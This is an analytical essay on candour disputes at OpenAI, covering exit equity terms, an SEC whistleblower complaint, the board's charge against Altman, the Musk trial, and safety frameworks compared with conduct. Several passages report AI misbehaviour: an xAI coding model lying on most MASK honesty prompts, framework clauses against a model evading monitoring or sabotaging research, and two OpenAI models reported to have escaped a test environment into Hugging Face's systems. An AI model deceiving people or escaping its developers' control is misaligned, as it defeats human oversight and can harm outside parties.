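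Carelessness therefore helps Altman, though it would count against most speakers. Suppose the helmet company's chief executive had initialled the laboratory report without reading it. If she told investors that all nine models had passed, her statement would be false and a court might well call her reckless. But if she said only that she had not known about the failures, she would be telling the truth. Altman had already admitted to something like carelessness when he wrote "and i should have".

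Altman's signature shows that he had access to the document and formally approved it. It can make the company responsible for the terms even if he didn't read them, so the fact that the company is bound isn't evidence of what he knew. Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers, often relying on a summary. Piper found three signatures on the page, all Altman's, which is striking but adds little, because he could have signed in all three places without reading the page.

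Other circumstances make the innocent explanation less plausible. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Lawyers are more likely to point out an unusual clause to a client than a routine one. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge.

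The signature makes it more likely that Altman knew, but it falls well short of proof. Better evidence would be a lawyer's covering note explaining the clause, Altman's comments on a draft, or a departing employee's complaint that reached him, but none of these has become public.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, was much less cautious. In April 2025 he and 11 other former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov declared Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Futurism reported that Altman had also denied knowledge at a meeting of all staff, shortly before Vox published the documents. A denial at a staff meeting is more deliberate than a single post, but Markov seems to have thought it false because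 of the same signature. He worked for a rival, although he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who also heard the states' case against Meta, declined to accept the brief because its factual assertions did not help her decide the legal issues, so she never tested Markov's account.

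### Stronger evidence against Kwon and the company

The evidence about what Kwon knew is stronger. The separation letter he signed told departing employees plainly what they had to do to keep their units. That language is hard to miss, though an assistant may have applied his signature to a template. By his own account, his team had found the problem about a month before the apology. OpenAI was still using exit papers with such terms, bearing Lightcap's signature, on 29 April. Kwon could blame slow paperwork for the continued use of the terms in those last weeks, but he can't easily claim that he didn't know about them.

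OpenAI's statement of 17 May is also easier to challenge than Altman's denial, because the challenge does not depend on what any one person knew. The company told the public that it would not cancel the equity of people who declined to sign, but it had told departing employees in its separation letter that they were "required to sign" to keep their equity. OpenAI misled the employees if it never meant to carry out that threat, and misdescribed its policy to the public if it did. It might also have changed the policy that day, but then "This statement reflects reality" was at best a half-truth, since Piper had asked whether anything had changed.

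OpenAI may well have been accurate in saying that it had never taken back vested equity, and no former employee in Vox's reports described a cancellation. But that assurance did not address the threat to stop people from selling their equity. When asked about this, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This reply addressed concerns about people who join competitors, but not about those who refuse to sign.

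### The money at stake and the release

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, had refused to sign when he left. Piper reported that he had publicly confirmed giving up what would probably have been a huge sum. OpenAI's later promise covered people who had not signed, so under its terms he should have kept his equity. He could not have known that when he refused, so his willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he took the threat seriously.

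Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, said in a post on 24 May that he had signed the agreement more than a year earlier "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (reproduced in Fortune, 2024).

The release was hard for outsiders to confirm. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, written soon afterwards, noted that OpenAI had emailed some former employees to release them, but that few people had publicly confirmed this. Because the agreement had forbidden signers to mention it, a former employee who stayed silent might have been content, cautious or still bound by it.

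### Why OpenAI conceded so quickly

OpenAI promised release five days after the first report, whereas the dispute over its compute pledge has lasted more than two years. The documents themselves explain much of the difference. The decisive clauses were a few sentences long, and readers could understand them without knowing about sampling or denominators. The exit papers were also dated and signed, while the Ohio pension fund lost many of its claims against Meta because it could not say who had written or received a document. And OpenAI had to give the papers to the people most likely to object to them, so Piper could obtain copies without the company's cooperation.

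OpenAI also gave up little by making this concession. It said it had never used the power to cancel equity, and losing that power was a much smaller sacrifice than giving a research team a fifth of its chips. The first report had caused what Vox's sources called a firestorm among current employees, who could expect to face the same terms when they left. A company with more to lose might have fought longer over equally clear documents.

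According to Kwon, the provision was about five years old when it became public. The secrecy clause had kept most of the people who knew about it from disclosing it.

### The complaint to the SEC

The SEC received a letter about the same agreements that summer. On 13 July, The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) described the seven-page letter to the commissioners, which was dated 1 July and concerned a formal complaint that remains confidential. The letter was on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

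Their lawyers listed four violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- They had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
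- They had to give up the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers went to the SEC, as Haugen had, but they did not allege that the company misled investors. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

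Such a claim needs much less evidence than Haugen's did. The SEC does not have to find a false statement, or show that investors would have cared or that there was a connection to a sale of shares. The rule's text does not mention intent or require that the agreement silenced anyone. It applies to any "person", so it covers private companies too. According to The National Law Review, a federal court in New York has rejected the argument that the SEC exceeded its authority by making the rule that broad.

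But Rule 21F-17 protects only communications about possible securities violations. The press presented the complaint as one about warnings of AI's dangers, and the lawyers' letter also emphasized those dangers. The rule gives little help to an employee who thinks a model is unsafe unless they can connect the danger to a deception of investors, as Haugen's lawyers did.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit process, according to The Decoder. Neither point rules out a penalty for the older agreements. KBR, an engineering company, was the first company the SEC penalised under the rule. It paid $130,000 (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, *Rule 21F-17 Violations*) even though it agreed to correct its wording. OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy in January that affirms employees' right to report to the SEC and other agencies,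 but still forbids them to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

On 1 August 2024, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements, details of any SEC investigations since 2023, and every request by an employee to disclose information to federal authorities. Records of such requests would be evidence that OpenAI had made employees ask permission before making such disclosures.

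As of October 2026, the SEC has taken no publicly known action against OpenAI over the agreements. This complaint is separate from the inquiry the SEC opened after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023 (Fortune, 2024). As with Haugen's complaints, the lack of public action is little evidence about the merits, and the agency has been bringing fewer cases of every kind. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted 313 new enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year, the lowest number in a decade.

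The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined Foot Locker $148,000 over agreements in which 148 former employees gave up their right to whistleblower awards. The last of the four allegations against OpenAI is similar. In *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), Morrison Foerster inferred a rate of $1,000 per contract, well below many earlier penalties. At that rate, a company with several hundred such agreements would owe several hundred thousand dollars, a small sum for OpenAI, which was valued at about $80 billion when its terms became public.

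## The OpenAI board's charge that Sam Altman was not candid

Altman's truthfulness was already in dispute when he said in May 2024 that he had not known about OpenAI's exit terms. The company's board had dismissed him six months earlier, on 17 November 2023. OpenAI's announcement (2023) said that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no examples and did not say when he had not been candid or about what.

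Four directors made the decision. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and the other three did not work there. Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre. They sat on the board of a nonprofit that controlled the business behind ChatGPT, and their job was to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. They relied on the chief executive for much of what they knew about the company.

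"Not consistently candid" can describe lies, half-truths or silence, so readers could not tell what the directors thought Altman had done. OpenAI agreed to rehire him four days later. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the new board, said over 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return. Most of them presumably knew no more of the details than the public did, so their support is weak evidence about whether he had misled the board.

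### The particulars that emerged later

The details came out over the next two and a half years, mainly from three people. Toner described several incidents in an interview in May 2024. Sutskever had written a long memo to the outside directors before the dismissal, and he answered lawyers' questions about it under oath in October 2025. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer when Altman was dismissed, gave sworn testimony that a court heard in May 2026.

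| Allegation against Altman | Who made it, and when | Supporting document | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | Toner, May 2024 | She cited none | Taylor cited a law firm's review and did not address the example |
| He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner, May 2024 | She cited none | As above |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner, May 2024; the New Yorker, April 2026 | The New Yorker drew on Sutskever's memos | Taylor replied to Toner as above |
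| He lied to directors to get Toner off the board | Toner, May 2024 | She cited none | As above |
| He told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Sutskever's memo, 2023; Murati, May 2026 | Screenshots from Murati | Altman testified that he was honest |
| He told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | Sutskever's memo, 2023, and deposition, October 2025 | The memo | As above |

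Toner gave her account on the TED AI Show, and Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* printed the transcript. She said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter when it came out in November 2022. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, both worked at OpenAI and almost certainly knew about the release, so she presumably meant the outside directors, or the board as a body. An email or minutes from before the launch could refute her, but Taylor's reply mentioned none.

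Here Altman is accused of staying silent, which Rule 10b-5(b) would not cover. A board can reasonably apply a stricter standard, because it depends on the chief executive to volunteer what it needs to know. In Altman's defence, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", and he may honestly have thought that it did not need the board's attention, since the launch looked far less important at the time than it does now.

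The allegation about the Startup Fund amounts to a charge of telling a half-truth. According to Toner, Altman constantly described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company but did not mention that he owned the fund. His description could be literally accurate, since the legal owner of a fund does not necessarily receive its profits. But directors judging his independence would have wanted to know that he owned the fund. Of Toner's examples, this is probably the easiest to settle from documents, using the fund's ownership records and whatever Altman had written to the board about his interests.

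Toner's allegation about safety is more serious, because overseeing safety was a large part of the board's job. She said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and that they therefore could not judge how well those processes worked. But she did not say which processes or what he had told the board. The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 also covered the subject. Tech Brew summarised the directors' case against Altman as an allegation that he had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols.

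Her last example concerned a research paper she had co-written, which seemed to criticise OpenAI and favour its rival Anthropic. She said that after the paper appeared, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he told Altman or others he supported her removal. Altman could therefore have wanted her gone for reasons that another director shared. That does not excuse lying, but no public record shows what he told the other directors.

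Toner acknowledged that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident, but argued that there were too many incidents. That can be a good argument. If five independent incidents each have a 70 per cent chance of being innocent, the chance that all five are innocent is only 17 per cent. But if the evidence for all five comes from one person, that person's error or grudge could affect all of it, and the calculation no longer holds.

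### Sutskever's memo and its sources

Much of the written evidence came from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that "most or all" of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from her. The outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to write it. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

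OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo and asked Sutskever how he knew what it alleged. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor where Altman used to work, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Sutskever had not checked it with Lightcap. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, according to Tech Brew. Sutskever also had not spoken to several other people whom the memo named as witnesses, and when Eddy asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

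He conceded that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He now thought that secondhand information should lead to further investigation. The memo had suggested that the directors talk to particular employees, but he did not know whether they ever did. He also said the process that led to the dismissal was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience.

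But he did not withdraw the charge. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view of one of the incidents, he said no. Some of the memo also concerned his own experiences. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. If Altman did so knowingly, he was deceiving at least one of them, though he may have been undecided or reluctant to disappoint either man.

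Sutskever's interests are mixed. For at least a year, he had considered removing Altman and had waited for a board without a majority "obviously friendly" to Altman, which suggests that he was not neutral when he collected evidence. He also runs a competing company. But Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reported that he told the court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he had a great deal to lose by damaging the company.

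Sutskever's change of sides in 2023 also helps Altman less than it seems to, because a director can think that a chief executive lied and still conclude that removing him would do more damage than keeping him. Within days of voting to dismiss Altman, Sutskever signed a letter calling for his return. He testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

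### What Murati said about the safety review

The most specific allegation concerns OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass this group. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026), from the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks, adds that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. She said she confirmed that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

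Sutskever's memo had a section on what is apparently the same incident, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo. He got both the story and the screenshots from Murati, so the memo doesn't independently confirm her account, but it does show that she was telling the story in 2023, well before the lawsuit.

This allegation does better than the others on the five questions for a gap claim. Murati identified what Altman said, and Kwon can say whether his department had given that advice. The allegation does not depend on whether the model was dangerous or whether it eventually went through the review. Sutskever said he did not know whether it had.

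An innocent explanation is still possible. Suppose a lawyer tells Altman that a model may not need a full review if it is only a minor update. Altman could take that as permission and tell others the lawyer had given it, and the lawyer would later deny having done so. The messages between Altman and Kwon would show whether something like this happened.

Even if Murati is right, Altman made this statement to her, not to the directors. The incident would support their view that they could not rely on his word, but it would not be direct evidence that he lacked candour in communicating with them, which was the board's accusation.

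### What the Musk trial decided

Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. Altman's candour with the board came up mainly because it bore on his credibility as a witness. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described Musk's lawyers using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack that credibility in cross-examination.

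Toner testified by video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Murati said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, though she also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives.

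Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026 and said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI argued that Musk was suing mainly to weaken a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the deadline was three years and that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The case was moving to an appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested*.

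OpenAI won, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been candid with his board. A ruling on the merits might not have settled it either. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) describes the main claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Jurors could have decided those claims without deciding what Altman told the directors about ChatGPT or safety reviews. The trial was still useful because the accusers repeated their accounts under oath and opposing lawyers could question them.

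### The law firm's review

The most thorough inquiry into the dismissal was private. OpenAI (2023) had two of its new directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, oversee it, and they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and that he would rejoin it.

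Both sides can find support in the summary. WilmerHale concluded that the November 2023 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. Taylor also told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But WilmerHale found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

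The first conclusion, that the statement accurately gives the board's reasons, means only that the directors dismissed Altman because they thought he had not been candid. They could still have been wrong, and the summary does not say whether he misled them about ChatGPT, the fund or anything else. The phrase "did not mandate removal" also leaves that question open, because a board may keep a chief executive who has sometimes been less than candid.

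WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Taylor relied on this finding when he answered Toner. The finding appears to conflict with Toner's complaint about safety processes, but both can be true if the directors were not worried about a particular product and objected to being unable to trust Altman's account of how OpenAI checked its products.

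According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the review produced no written report. OODA Loop had written in 2024 that the lawyers "submitted their report", which may refer to a spoken briefing. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale briefed the committee several times. Companies sometimes prefer spoken findings because a written report can leak or reach an opponent in a lawsuit, so the lack of one does not show that the findings were bad for Altman. But without one, outsiders cannot compare the summary with a fuller account. The people who approved the summary also had an interest in the outcome, since OpenAI had already rehired Altman. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

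### A confidential statement and a confidential record

In the dispute over Facebook's hate-speech figures, the company's statements were public, and only the internal estimate had to leak. In the OpenAI dispute, outsiders lack both the statements and the internal evidence, because Altman spoke in private to a handful of people and OpenAI holds the minutes, emails and safety records that might contradict him. Much of what has become public relies on memory. Toner was speaking 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Sutskever answered many questions by saying he did not remember.

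The directors were in a much better position because they knew what Altman had told them and could have asked Kwon, Lightcap and others whether it was true before they acted. They told very few people because, as Toner explained, they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. That fear may have been justified, but the secrecy prevented checks that would have made their charge more convincing.

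A board can replace a chief executive because it no longer trusts him. It does not have to meet a court's standard of proof, or show that any one statement was a lie or that he intended to deceive. The OpenAI board's evidence may therefore have been enough to justify dismissing Altman, but not enough for an outsider to conclude that he lied.

### The SEC's inquiry into what investors heard

The board's accusation soon drew the SEC's attention. A chief executive who has misled his directors may also have misled investors. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, which summarised a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, SEC officials in New York sent OpenAI a subpoena in December 2023, the month after Altman's dismissal. The SEC was examining Altman's internal communications and had asked senior OpenAI officials to preserve documents.

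Some of the Journal's sources called the investigation a predictable response to the board's statement. One said the SEC had not pointed to any specific statement by Altman that it considered misleading. The inquiry is therefore evidence that the agency took the board's words seriously, but not that it had found that investors were deceived. Employees were selling OpenAI shares at the time, so a false statement to buyers could have fallen under Rule 10b-5.

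The law firm WilmerHale found that the board did not act out of concern over statements to investors. That finding does not settle the SEC's question of whether those statements were accurate. The SEC does not appear to have announced any result or brought a case.

### Altman's assurances about nonprofit control

Altman made some of his statements about OpenAI's structure in public, unlike his remarks to the board. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that a nonprofit controlled the company, that investors' and staff's earnings from it were capped, and that the nonprofit existed mainly to benefit humanity. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The new company would take over operational control, and the nonprofit would keep shares.

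The 12 former employees who tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 contrasted the plan with such assurances. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports their argument that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people who worried about AI safety. Some had reportedly turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because of that control. Todor Markov, who had also accused Altman of lying about the exit terms, called OpenAI's charter "a smokescreen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company.

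The Senate testimony is weak evidence of deception. Altman was describing OpenAI's structure in May 2023, and the former employees treated the nonprofit's control as real, since they objected to losing it. Six months after he testified, the nonprofit's board used that control to dismiss him. The directors backed down within days, which suggests that their power was weaker in practice than on paper, but Altman could hardly have known in May how a fight with the board would end.

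OpenAI announced the plan 19 months after the hearing, so it may have changed its mind in between, perhaps because it needed far more money than it had foreseen. Showing that Altman misled the senators would require a document from before the hearing in which he was already planning to end the nonprofit's control or the cap on profits. Even then, his description of the existing structure would be accurate, and the objection would be that he had left out the plan.

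OpenAI also changed its plan in May 2025, a few weeks after the former employees' filing, and said the nonprofit would keep control. Under the structure it completed that October, the nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors, but investors' returns are no longer capped. Altman's statement about control therefore fits the present arrangement better than his statement about capped profits.

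The assurances to recruits were closer to promises, because a person accepting a job cares about how the company will behave in later years. Here too, a complainant would have to show what the people who gave the assurances intended at the time. OpenAI can reasonably say that it saw the nonprofit structure as a means to its mission. Sutskever gave that view some support at the trial when he denied ever promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and said that its mission was "larger than its nonprofit or for-profit structure", according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. But what he told Musk does not establish what recruiters told job candidates.

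One of the former employees' examples may not depend on a later change of plan. The "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded rival that is close to building human-level AI. The former employees argued that the restructuring would make this commitment impossible to believe. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article, Dario Amodei wrote in his private notes that he discovered in 2019, as Microsoft's first investment closed, that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger.

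Amodei now runs Anthropic, so his notes about the veto need confirmation from OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. If the veto existed, anyone at OpenAI who knew of it and cited the clause to a job candidate in 2022 without mentioning the veto was telling a half-truth, whatever the company decided later. Proving what the candidate heard would take an old email or, again, someone's memory.

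## Safety frameworks and safety reports checked against what companies did

Safety frameworks are easier to examine than Altman's private remarks to his directors because developers publish them. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a safety report, called a system card, that describes the tests and safeguards, so anyone can compare the report with the framework.

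"We take safety seriously" is puffery, but a safety framework contains conditional rules, such as not releasing a model with a certain capability until certain safeguards are in place. A reader can check whether a model had that capability and, if so, whether the safeguards were in place before its release.

Rules with numbers are the easiest to check. Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes one in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that coding models act on their own, which arguably increases the risk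 that they escape control.

Google set no numerical threshold but promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later that it had run additional ones. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and from that timing she infers that Deep Think may have been running on an unannounced model. Her case doesn't depend on this inference, because a score that nearly triples looks like a material increase whichever model produced it.

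### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, in February 2026. Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework" (Fortune, 2026). But in its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level and was treating it as High because it could not rule that out. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

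OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong security controls and protections against misuse by outsiders for a model with High cybersecurity capability. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. The worry is that a model that is good at hacking and has access to OpenAI's own systems could get around the company's monitoring or sabotage its research.

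OpenAI did not claim to have met the requirement on misalignment. Its staff were already using the model, and its monitoring reviewed the model's actions only afterward. OpenAI wrote in the card that such monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It then added a note saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant that these safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

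The Midas Project rejected this explanation. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group alleged OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that had taken effect the month before. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the law, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

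These critics didn't need a leak, because they compared two documents that OpenAI had published itself. For the same reason, nobody disputed the wording, the dates, or whether OpenAI knew what both documents contained, and the dispute was over what one clause meant.

| Passage in the framework | Which reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The column of safeguards requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy | The Midas Project's |
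| The column of risks describes the danger of a model bypassing its controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard answers a listed risk | OpenAI's |
| A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High in any tracked category | Either, because the entry is about autonomy but does not make it a condition |

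On the wording alone, the Midas Project has the better case. The column listing OpenAI's obligations already contains one condition, large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could have added a second there if it had wanted one. But OpenAI's reading has some basis in the 2025 document, which already contained the words "in conjunction with", and there would be little point in guarding against an escape the model could not carry out.

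Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and its evidence was weak. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on proxies. It also wrote there that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre had also found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular. Its autonomy could also have improved without reaching the level in the framework, which is enough to carry out something like a serious cyberattack unaided.

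OpenAI applied a different burden of proof to each capability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had not seen evidence of autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the clause.

The evidence that OpenAI broke a rule is stronger than the evidence that it deceived anyone. OpenAI disclosed in the card that its monitoring fell short and explained how it read the clause, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding the discrepancy. Someone who read only the card's introduction, with its assurance about "activating the associated safeguards", could still have been misled.

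The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly use its February defence for these models. This does not show that the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

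Several experts told Nolan that the models might even have reached the framework's highest level, Critical, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed, but conceded that the threshold was vague. A model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, but said it would publish a technical report after a review.

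### What SB 53 forbids

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that doesn't comply breaks the law even if it intended to comply when it wrote the framework. That intention would usually be a defence to fraud.

The law separately forbids two kinds of deceptive statement:

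- No developer of such models may make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about its management of that risk.
- A developer above the revenue threshold may not make one about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The law applies even if the statement has no connection to a sale of shares, so it covers a blog post or a system card from a private company.

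The law makes an exception for a statement "made in good faith and ... reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a company that sincerely believes something unreasonable is not protected. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. If the Attorney General challenged that statement, OpenAI could argue that it had honestly and reasonably read its own clause to require autonomy. Drafts of the framework from early 2025 would be good evidence of whether it had, as would staff messages about what a High rating would require. An insider could therefore add a great deal to a case that outsiders built from public documents. The law contains no similar defence for a company that fails to follow its framework.

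Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill cut that maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There is no publicly known enforcement action over the model.

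SB 53 also protects some of the employees best placed to notice a false statement. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and may not retaliate against one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

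An employee who finds that a system card contradicts internal test results can therefore report the contradiction without having to describe it as a deception of shareholders. But "covered employee" includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The amendments also removed contractors from the new protections. The new law provides no award like the SEC's and does not protect reports to journalists. It does require larger developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

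### A published security statement in court: SolarWinds

The SEC had already tried to hold a company to its published account of its safeguards, in a case about computer security. In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, disclosed that hackers had compromised its main product, Orion, and could use it to reach many customers' systems. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of defrauding investors by overstating the company's security practices and playing down known risks, as The Hacker News (2025) recounted.

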